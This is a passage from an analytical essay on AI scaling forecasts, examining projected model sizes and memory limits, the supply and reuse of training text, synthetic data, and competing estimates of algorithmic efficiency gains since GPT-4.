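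| Feynman, second year | 2030 | 740 TB | 14 ms | 4 | 2.9 quadrillion |

The rows from 2027 onwards depend on Nvidia's plans and on guesses about memory chips that nobody makes yet. All the limits are also somewhat too high, because they ignore delays in the network and the calculations.

By early 2024 the leading developers had enough compute to train a model of about 4 trillion parameters, but their servers could run a model of only about 1 trillion at a good speed. This serving limit rose more than twentyfold when racks replaced eight-chip servers. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, thought to have several trillion parameters, before it had those racks, so it had to serve the model slowly and at high cost.

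### From 10 trillion to 1.4 quadrillion

The same forecaster combined the memory limits with estimates of training compute to project how large the biggest models would be.

| Year | Pretraining compute, FLOP | Sparsity | Active parameters | Total parameters | Multiple of GPT-4's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 8 | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 6 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 8 | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 17 |
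| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 30 | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 130 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 30 | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 360 |
| 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 30 | 26 trillion | 790 trillion | 440 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 30 | 48 trillion | 1.4 quadrillion | 780 |

Each training run lasts three months and uses 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. The best number of tokens per active parameter is 120 at a sparsity of 8 and 240 at a sparsity of 30, both extrapolated from the 40 that Meta found for its dense Llama 3 models. Developers have up to 200 trillion tokens of unique text. When they need more, they make up half the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude, by repeating text and half by making the model bigger. By 2031 this makes the model about four times larger than it would be with unlimited text, so part of the projected growth is due to the shortage of text.

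The leap from 30 to 240 trillion parameters in 2028 comes largely from assuming that developers will raise sparsity above 8. If they kept it at 8, the same compute would give a model of about 75 trillion parameters. One reader found the leap implausible, since the best model of mid-2024 probably had 400 billion. The forecaster replied that it looks more dramatic than it is, because training compute rises only 15 times from 2026 to 2028, and effective compute perhaps 20 times after allowing for sparsity and scarce text.

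Another reader objected to the ratio of tokens to parameters. Under the Farseer law, the best ratio keeps rising with compute, which would make the models smaller. The forecaster expected a roughly stable ratio and noted that Farseer's experiments stopped at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly two millionths of the compute in the 2026 run. Neither side has data near the scale of that run. The reader also noted that outsiders don't know how much text the laboratories hold, and that more text would mean smaller models.

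Another objection was that DeepSeek already spreads the experts of one model over many separate servers, so memory may limit model size less than it seems to. The forecaster doubted that this would work well for the largest models, and described the projections as sizes that companies would have little reason to stay far below, rather than as upper limits. A reader also cited reports that the large Rubin Ultra racks were running late, which would delay the whole second half of the table.

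The 2027 row looks too high for a different reason. It assumes that one run gets a full gigawatt of chips, but customers and experiments need those chips too. A run of 2 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP is more likely. Under the same assumptions, that suits a model of 13 to 22 trillion total parameters, or 7 to 12 times GPT-4's. If a company ignored quality and built the largest model the 2027 hardware could hold, the model would have 83 trillion parameters, still only 46 times as many as GPT-4.

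### Would anyone pay to run it?

In 2024, Erdil estimated that existing hardware could serve a version of GPT-4 scaled up 50 times, to around 100 trillion parameters, for $3,000 per million output tokens at 10 to 20 tokens per second. That is $108 to $216 per hour of continuous output, close to the cost of hiring a person. He guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters and longer reasoning. He gave a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after the 2025 generation.

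The 2026 projection is far more optimistic about price. Its 240-trillion-parameter model has only six times as many active parameters as the 2026 model, and Rubin chips should do each operation for a little over half the cost. If the 2026 model sells at Claude Fable 5's price, the larger one could cost about $33 per million input tokens and $165 per million output tokens.

Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from hardware and sparsity. Erdil scaled up active parameters along with the total, and holding his model at 4 bits per parameter would have taken about 90 H200 servers. If large racks and sparse designs arrive on schedule, price will probably not rule out models of 100 trillion parameters. Customers would still have to prefer them to smaller models that think longer for the same money, and comparing the two will take experiments.

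### What a parameter count measures

In 2022, the smallest model to score over 60% on MMLU had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, according to Scientific American, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, about 1/140 as many, had done the same. Parameter count alone is therefore an unreliable measure of progress.

Li's data show that better training has improved reasoning in models of a given size but not their knowledge of facts, which still depends on the number of parameters. Among open-weight models with the same number of parameters, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points for every month of later release. Scores on obscure facts rose by about 0.1 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The reviewers who found the errors in the first version tested this result in several ways, and it held up.

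Total parameters matter more than active ones for recalling facts. Among mixture-of-experts models, total size explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active size explained 41%. Letting models think before answering added only 2.3 points on average, since thinking can't recover a fact that the model never stored. Li concludes that scaling still works and that popular benchmarks have stopped measuring what it adds. That conclusion is fair but limited, because a model with a search engine can look up many of the facts it lacks, which makes limited storage one of the easier shortcomings to work around.

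Aschenbrenner's forecast doesn't require a thousandfold increase in parameters either. He projected 2 to 3 orders of magnitude more physical compute than GPT-4. If developers divide that equally between parameters and text, active parameters grow 10 to 32 times, from 280 billion to between 3 and 9 trillion. The thousandfold growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 began with a very small model and ended with a sparse one. A second jump in ability could come from a much smaller increase.

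## Is there enough data?

Under Chinchilla's rule, each tenfold increase in compute requires about three times as much training text, but the stock of human-written text grows by a few percent a year. Aschenbrenner considered the resulting shortage, known as the data wall, the most serious threat to his forecast. On current estimates, it will make the largest training runs of 2027 somewhat less efficient but won't prevent them.

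### How much text is there?

The best-known estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they revised in 2024. They take Google's index as a stand-in for the part of the web that search engines can reach, and put it at 250 billion pages. Samples from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, suggest about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

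250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Drawing each number from a range instead of using only the central values gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that uncertainty comes from the number of pages. Common Crawl alone holds about 130 trillion tokens.

Much of this text is spam or duplication. Villalobos and colleagues conclude from two filtering experiments that developers can use 10% to 40% of it without making the model worse. That is 51 to 204 trillion tokens of the median estimate. They then multiply by three to five, because training on the same text more than once can still improve a model, and get an "effective stock" of around 400 trillion tokens.

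Training sets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, and the largest in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. Combining that trend with a projection of training compute, they expect training sets to reach the size of the effective stock in 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. A training run on that much data would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If developers use five times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens per parameter, training sets would reach that size a year earlier, and the run would use only 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

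The group's earlier work wrongly predicted that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. The revised estimate relies on filtered web pages, after other researchers found that these could train better models than curated collections.

### What do developers use now?

Open-weight models are well below these limits. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024, none of them written by other language models, according to Tramel's *synthetic pretraining tracker*. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens, which other models' tokenizers would count as more than 15 trillion. According to Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, on top of the roughly 16 trillion already used to train Kimi K2. The pretraining data for GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, grew from 23 to 28.5 trillion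 tokens, according to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*.

At 2.4 times a year, training sets would have grown from 10 trillion tokens to 58 trillion by 2026. But these developers have far less compute than OpenAI or Google. With 40 billion active parameters, GLM-5 took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, a third of what GPT-4 took. Under Chinchilla's rule, the optimal amount of data for that budget is only 5 trillion tokens. Z.ai used almost six times as many, which suggests that it was not limited by the supply of text.

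The same rule, applied to Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-6 Astra's compute, implies about 56 trillion training tokens. That is more than any open-weight developer covered here has reported using, but within the estimated stock of data.

### What is a repeated token worth?

Most large language models before 2023 were trained on each piece of text roughly once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of repeating text. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens. In some runs they fixed the amount of unique text and varied the model's size and the number of passes over the text, or epochs. In others they fixed the compute and replaced fresh text with repeats of a smaller sample. Each smaller sample was a subset of the larger ones, so a lucky choice of documents couldn't explain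 the results.

A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion tokens once. To describe such results, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the token count D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective count:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of repeats after the first pass. R* is a fitted constant of about 15 that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. (They discount surplus parameters in a similar way.) The formula gives these values:

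| Passes over the text | Equivalent passes of fresh text | Value of the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 65% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 38% |
| 32 | 14.1 | 13% |
| No limit | 16.0 | 0% |

Four passes over the same text are worth about as much as 3.7 passes over new text, a shortfall of 7%. Loss depends only weakly on the amount of text, so this shortfall raises the data term of the Chinchilla formula by less than 3%. The sixteenth pass uses as much compute as the first but adds little more than a third as much training value. Aschenbrenner wrote that returns fall to nil after 16 passes, which is somewhat too low by these figures.

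In another respect, the formula is too optimistic, because the loss it predicts never rises with extra passes over the same text. In practice, a model trained on the same text too many times overfits, meaning that it memorises the text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in runs with 44 passes, where the actual loss was much higher than the formula predicted.

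### Do large models tolerate less repetition?

Three studies from 2026 revise the formula but reach different conclusions about what happens as models grow. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) keep the full token count and add a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to R × N/U, where R is the number of repeats, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. They then used the 2023 law and the new one to divide the same compute between model size and passes over 500 million unique tokens. The 2023 law gave a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes, while the new law gave one with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which reached a loss about 0.09 lower.

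Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, let R* shrink as models and datasets grow. Extrapolating from models of up to 600 million parameters, they conclude that four passes is right only for models of around 3 billion parameters at Chinchilla's ratio, and that larger models should make fewer. For a model with 6.5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion unique tokens, their fitted constants imply that unlimited repetition would help no more than a tenth of a pass over fresh text. But that model is 10,000 times the size of the largest one they trained.

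Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trace much of the disagreement to what each experiment keeps constant. When they trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When they increased unique text along with model size, the best number for web text stayed near four at every size. They also find that repeated tokens drop to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, where D/N is the number of tokens per parameter. This gives about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 300.

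The two studies disagree on whether models tolerate more or less repetition as tokens per parameter increase. Chai and Xiong have the better method because they compare runs on repeated text directly with measured runs on fresh text. Qin and colleagues infer the value of repeating text by working backwards through a fitted curve, which magnifies small errors. Both studies used models much smaller than GPT-4.

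A shortage of data may also hurt the leading models more than it would hurt dense ones. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixtures of experts overfit to repeated data more than dense models do, based on models with up to 8.5 billion total parameters.

### How much text would the largest run of 2027 need?

A run that matched the compute trend at the end of 2027 would use 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a little more than competition for chips makes likely. At 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20, so C = 6ND becomes C = 6D²/20, and

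D = √(20 × 5 × 10²⁷ ÷ 6) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁴

That is about 129 trillion tokens for a model with 6.5 trillion active parameters. The table also shows the higher ratios, 120 and 240, that the model-size forecaster assumed for mixtures of experts.

| Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Tokens needed | Passes over 100 trillion | Passes over 30 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.5 trillion | 129 trillion | 1.3 | 4.3 |
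| 120 | 2.6 trillion | 316 trillion | 3.2 | 10.5 |
| 240 | 1.9 trillion | 447 trillion | 4.5 | 14.9 |

The larger stock, 100 trillion tokens, is the middle of the usable range for the whole indexed web. The smaller one is what remains of Common Crawl after simple deduplication, according to *Situational Awareness*. A company that crawls the web for itself can therefore expect to make one to five passes over its data, which does little harm under most of these laws. A company that relies on Common Crawl's free archive would need ten or more passes for a sparse model. Its repeated tokens would then be less than half as useful as fresh ones, by Chai and Xiong's formula.

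A developer short of text can also train on it only once and use the compute for a larger model. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a dense model with 28 trillion parameters, trained once on 30 trillion tokens, would need 1.8 times as much compute as an ideally balanced run to perform equally well. The shortage would set the developer back about half a year of growth in compute, and the larger model would be more expensive to run.

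The extra compute needed rises steeply after that. A model trained on one pass over 30 trillion tokens can't beat a balanced run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, however large the model is. With 100 trillion tokens, the limit is about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. These are long extrapolations, but they give a reason to expect that a shortage of text will slow scaling gradually before stopping it.

### Can models write their own training text?

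Models can generate enough text. OpenAI's were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year at that rate. But this text is useful for training only if a model learns something from it that it hadn't already learned from human-written text.

Rephrasing existing documents helps small models. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text, plus up to 32 encyclopedia-style rewrites of each document by Llama 3.1 8B. This worked as well as having 1.48 times as much real text, and further rewrites seemed unlikely to add much. Inserting explanations of how one passage leads to the next raised the figure to 1.80. Llama had learned from trillions of tokens, so some of the gain may be knowledge passed on from a stronger model, though Kim and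 colleagues doubt that this explains all of it.

Rephrasing text can also be a better use of compute than repeating it. *RePro* (2025) compared the two with equal compute for a one-billion-parameter model, and rewriting low-quality pages worked better than training four times on the best 40% of the original text. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), training the rewriting model and producing the text took 27% of total compute for a 400-million-parameter model and 19% for a 1.1-billion-parameter model, so the share fell as model size increased.

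The benefit may also shrink as models grow. Qin and colleagues project that paraphrases stop helping once the model being trained has around 7 billion parameters. But their paraphrases came from a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and a large model would probably gain more from paraphrases generated by a stronger one. Public synthetic collections are also much smaller than what a frontier training run needs. The one released with *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) has 486 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 129 trillion in the example above.

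The best-known danger is model collapse. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained repeatedly on their own output lost track of the original distribution of human text, and their writing became more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained a fresh model on a mix of real text and the output of an identical earlier model, and the new model clearly outperformed the earlier one. This shows that collapse is avoidable, but the experiment covered one round with 200 million real tokens, and repeating the process over many generations of models would be riskier.

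Synthetic data works most reliably where a program can check the answers. AlphaGeometry, a system for solving geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic examples. Automatic checking also lets reinforcement learning provide a training signal without new human text.

### Images, private messages and paid writers

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the world's images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. Even if a model could learn as much about language from each of these tokens as from a token of text, adding them to the indexed web would only quadruple the raw stock of data. Demand growing 2.4 times a year would absorb that increase in under two years.

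Private text would delay the shortage by a similar amount. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, and using all of them would add about a year and a half. No company could do so in practice, because rival firms own different parts of the data. Training on private messages would also seriously breach users' privacy, and much of the text is of poor quality. An AI company can learn from its own users' conversations, but Villalobos and colleagues don't estimate how much that would add.

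Developers also cannot simply pay people to write more text. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Paying experts does make sense for narrow subjects where good text is rare.

### Learning more from the same text

People learn from far less text than language models do, so better training methods might reduce the need for data. In 2025, Kim and colleagues studied how far a developer could get with a fixed 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. Their first finding was that the best weight decay for their largest models was about 30 times the usual value. Weight decay keeps pulling parameters towards zero, which discourages memorisation. With that change, making the model larger kept reducing the loss instead of eventually raising it. Lovelace and colleagues confirmed the effect,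 finding that strong weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

The second step was to train several models separately and average their predictions. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models raises that factor to 5.17. The gains persisted up to 1.6 billion tokens, the largest amount tested. A single small model trained on the output of eight others kept 83% of the improvement, so the final model needn't take much compute to run.

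If a factor of 3.75 carried over to the largest runs, 30 trillion tokens would be as useful as 110 trillion. But by the 6ND rule, those five models took roughly 10,000 times the compute that Chinchilla's ratio would assign to 200 million tokens. Methods like this suit a developer with more chips than text, but the leading companies will be short of chips through 2027. These methods are more immediately useful in narrow fields. Using 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, Kim and colleagues got better results than the usual method did with 73 billion.

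### Was Aschenbrenner's guess right?

In 2024 Aschenbrenner guessed that the laboratories would solve the data problem and might gain much capability by doing so. He compared ordinary pretraining to skimming a mathematics textbook, and suggested that models should work through a text as a student does, with an inner monologue and practice problems. He also relied on the confidence of insiders such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thought data would probably not be an obstacle. In 2023 Amodei had estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt scaling.

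Published research supports the direction of his guess. The most effective rewriting method in the 2026 experiments added explanations between passages, which is similar to the inner monologue he described. But the measured gains are factors of 1.5 to 4, in models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. He expected the best methods to stay secret, and no leading laboratory has published evidence of how well its own methods work at full scale.

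Data has not stalled progress so far, partly because there was more text available than he feared. He suggested that Llama 3 was already using nearly all of it, but by the later estimate, the whole indexed web holds several times as much as Llama 3 used. Training compute has only now grown to the point where a developer using only Common Crawl would have to train on the same text more than once. He also expected open-weight developers to fall behind once data ran short, but that hadn't happened by mid-2026, when Kimi K3 scored just below the best closed models.

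## How much do better algorithms add?

Aschenbrenner expected better algorithms to add 1 to 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, with a best guess of 2. Physical compute is on track to grow by little more than 2 OOMs by then, so algorithms would have to supply about half of the growth in effective compute. The historical record supports a rate close to the 0.5 OOMs a year he expected. But much of the past gain came from running a few inventions on far more compute, and GPT-4 already used those inventions.

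### Reading the trend off old models

The main historical basis for the rate is the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who estimated it from published results. They gathered more than 400 language models and kept the 231 or so with a known date, size, amount of training text and score. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and the scores measure how well each one predicts Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of news text. Written out, their time-dependent version of the Chinchilla formula is:

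L = (A/N^a) × e^(−g × t) + (B/D^b) × e^(−h × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h set how fast the two terms shrink when model size and data stay the same. They left out the constant E, which they could not estimate reliably from their data, after checking that it made little difference. A developer can shrink the first term either by adding parameters or by waiting for better methods, and comparing the two gives the rate of progress. The number of parameters needed for a given loss halves every (a/g) × ln 2 years, and the amount of text every (b/h) × ln 2 years. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the compute needed falls at the sum of the two rates.

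On this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a gain of 0.43 OOMs a year (0.25 to 0.80), or 2.1 OOMs (1.2 to 3.8) over the 4.8 years from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner's figures were therefore reasonable given the evidence he had.

Growth in physical compute still contributed more than better algorithms. Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a gain of 22,000 times from algorithms, while training compute grew about a million times. Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each factor contributed to the fall in loss between pairs of models, averaging over every order in which the factors could be added. Compute accounted for 60% to 95% of the fall and algorithms for 5% to 40%. Between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3, algorithms accounted for only 7%.

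The method has weaknesses that the interval doesn't capture. Compute and methods improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. No pair of models in the data shows a gain anywhere near 22,000 times. The formula also treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the study's lead author, called Parker Whitfill's criticism of this assumption potentially devastating, because it could mean the true growth rate is as little as a ninth of the estimate.

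### Removing the improvements one at a time

If algorithms really became 22,000 times more efficient, we should be able to identify which changes produced the gain. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to do this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They swapped one component at a time in a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters for an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

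| Improvement | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87× |
| A better rule for adjusting parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67× |
| A better way of marking each token's position | 1.44× |
| A better activation function, the step that lets a network represent more than straight-line relationships | 1.17× |
| A different schedule for shrinking the adjustments during training | under 1.05× |

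The compute savings from individual components don't multiply when the components are combined. When Gundlach's team reverted four components at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, not the 3.55 times expected from the separate tests. Going back to an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, increased the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 instead of the expected 21.7. An old component probably works worse among modern ones than it did in its original design, so testing components separately exaggerates their value.

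Published estimates for mixtures of experts, better text and better tokenizers raise the total to about 76 times. That leaves a factor of roughly 290 to explain.

The team found most of the missing gain by training models of different sizes. At a fairly high loss the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, and at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, it was 29 times as efficient. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012. Of this, 352 times comes from the transformer and 3.7 times from Chinchilla's rebalancing of parameters and data. Together they make up 88% of the gain, counted in OOMs. (For the 3.7, the team used the faulty 2022 constants. The corrected ones give about 2.4.)

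The general finding is more certain than these numbers. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimate extrapolates the curves about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs. Making the gap between the two slopes a quarter smaller gives a total of 485 times, while making it a quarter larger gives 35,860 times. But the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in these tests.

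Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a similar contrast. On a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, three improvements that help at any size saved a combined factor of 3.5, while Josephson puts the transformer's advantage at 10 to 50 times on large runs. The experiments support only the first figure. As a commenter on the LessWrong copy pointed out, the team tested just one improvement that it classed as scale-dependent. That improvement is meant to save memory when a model is running, and the team didn't measure that saving.

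### How a 10% saving becomes a fourfold one

An improvement depends on scale if it changes the slope of the loss curve instead of shifting the whole curve. Suppose the reducible loss, the part above the unavoidable minimum, falls with compute C as C^−0.090 under an old method and as C^−0.100 under a new one. Suppose also that at 10²⁰ FLOP the old method needs 1.1 times as much compute to match the new one.

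To match the new method at any other compute budget C, the old method needs compute proportional to C^(0.100/0.090), or C^1.11. The ratio of the old method's compute to the new method's therefore grows as C^0.11, or by 29% for every tenfold increase in C.

| Compute used with the new method, FLOP | Compute the old method needs, FLOP | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.1× |
| 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1.4× |
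| 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 2.4× |
| 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.0× |

The inventor made no further improvements between the first row and the last. The measured exponents are 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the gain grows much faster, by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in compute.

Mixtures of experts may belong in this category too. Gundlach's team counted them as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that found a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20 at 10²⁰. The two studies disagree about the size of the advantage over dense models, but in both it grows with compute.

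Scale also affects what researchers can discover. A laboratory limited to 10²⁰ FLOP might dismiss the gain from the new method in the table as measurement noise. Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, has described the opposite problem, in which many ideas look good on small runs but fail on large ones.

### Can the orders of magnitude still be added?

Aschenbrenner's total adds the OOMs of compute to the OOMs of algorithmic efficiency. In the example above, a developer who adopts the new method and goes from 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ FLOP gains 5 OOMs of physical compute and 0.6 of efficiency, or 5.6 in all. That sum is correct, but 0.56 of the 0.6 exists only because compute grew. A forecast that kept compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and still added 0.6 for better algorithms would be too high by 0.56 OOMs.

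*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case where better algorithms improve a model only up to a ceiling set by its training compute. Past that ceiling, new algorithms don't help until training compute grows. The limit is less rigid in practice, but algorithmic progress is still much slower when compute is fixed. Forethought uses the first version of the MIT study, which had a higher total than the current one, to compare a 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 with a gain of only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7.

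So the two halves of the forecast, compute and algorithms, are likely to succeed or fail together. If the largest runs fall short of the compute trend, algorithmic gains probably will too. That makes the low end of Aschenbrenner's range of 3 to 6 OOMs more likely than if the two were independent. If compute keeps growing, the extra gain from algorithms belongs in the total.

A harder problem is that the measured growth depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The efficiency of these models grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against dense transformers, assuming mixtures of experts have a constant twofold advantage. The forecast is about gains over GPT-4's methods, and GPT-4 was already a transformer trained on plenty of text per parameter. A trend that is steep mostly because of the switch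 from LSTMs is therefore weak evidence about progress after 2023.

GPT-2 was also a transformer, so Aschenbrenner's estimate of 1 to 2 OOMs of algorithmic progress for the first jump relies on the same trend and may be too high for the same reason. The comparison between the two jumps is therefore somewhat more reliable than either total.

None of this shows that progress has to slow down. Forethought suggests that each new level of compute may reveal improvements that nobody could have found with less. If so, the past rate is a poor guide to future progress, which could be faster or slower.

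### What if companies measure every few months?

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that scale inflates measured progress but argues that the effect is probably small. He asks whether AI systems that do AI research could cause runaway progress without more chips, but his argument applies to efficiency estimates in general.

He imagines a company that trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. The company calculates from the scaling curve for its 2025 methods that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. The gain is 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, the company would use its 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5.

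Davidson invented all these numbers, but the reasoning holds. Compute only triples between his two measurements, so scale can have only a limited effect. With the exponents in the worked example, half an order of magnitude more compute raises the gain by just 14%. Even with the much larger difference between transformers and LSTMs, the same increase in compute raises the gain by 56%.

This defense applies to the figures that companies calculate for themselves from one model to the next, but not to the historical trend, because Ho and colleagues fitted one rate to eleven years in which training compute grew enormously. Davidson is also guessing how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the constant-compute comparison.

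### Better methods or better text?

"Algorithmic progress" also includes gains from better training text, since a model trained on cleaner text needs less compute to reach the same score. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han tried to separate these gains from those due to better training methods. They chose one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and switching the text cut it by a factor of 12.

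Changing both together cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. That is a third of the 44 you would get by multiplying the two separate factors. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent. That is true of the test scores, but the compute savings overlap, much as the separate improvements did in the MIT experiments.

A rate of 1.57 times a year is only 0.2 OOMs, less than half of Ho and colleagues' estimate. The small scale of the runs probably explains part of the difference. Patel and Han add that many new designs mainly helped by keeping very large runs from breaking down, which doesn't show up as a saving on small ones. They also didn't test synthetic text or material written by paid experts.

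However, the gains from better text may shrink for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from careful selection, while a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. Forethought cites a study in which filtering stopped helping once there was enough compute. Most of the collections that Patel and Han used are also selections from Common Crawl, and there is a limit to how far developers can refine the same archive.

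### Why falling prices prove little

Another way to estimate efficiency is to track the price of a given level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes such an estimate from Gundlach's group of about 3× a year. This is close to the 8-month halving time and to a guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, but the agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the three figures measure different things.

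Gundlach's group used only open models, to control for competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. But the result still reflects the cost of running a model, which can fall while the cost of training it rises.

A lower price per token doesn't necessarily mean that training has become more efficient. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with a quarter as many parameters can reach the same loss if it trains on about 29 trillion tokens, which takes 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating each token then takes a quarter as much compute, so the price could fall by 75%, but training takes more than five times as much. Inferring training efficiency from the price would suggest a fourfold gain even though the methods hadn't changed.

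According to Patel and Han, developers may train leading models on up to 100 times more text than is compute-optimal. Distillation and better serving software also lower prices. Aschenbrenner supports his rate with price evidence from the MATH test, but that evidence implies a rate at least three times as high.

### How much since GPT-4?

Recent estimates based on finished models are much higher than the older trend. Anson Ho's best guess in 2026, which includes post-training, is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Aaron Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a median estimate of 16-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's summary.

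| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | OOMs from GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | public methods and text, small runs | 1.57× | 0.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | pretraining, measured against LSTMs | 2.1× | 1.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | pretraining | 2.7× | 2.1 |
| Aschenbrenner's trend | base models | 3.2× | 2.4 |
| Anson Ho's 2026 guess | all training | 10× | 4.8 |
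| Scher's median | mostly pretraining, later models catching up with earlier ones | 16× | 5.8 |

The last column assumes that each rate holds for the whole period. The high estimates rest on few models and can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, efficiency would grow by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

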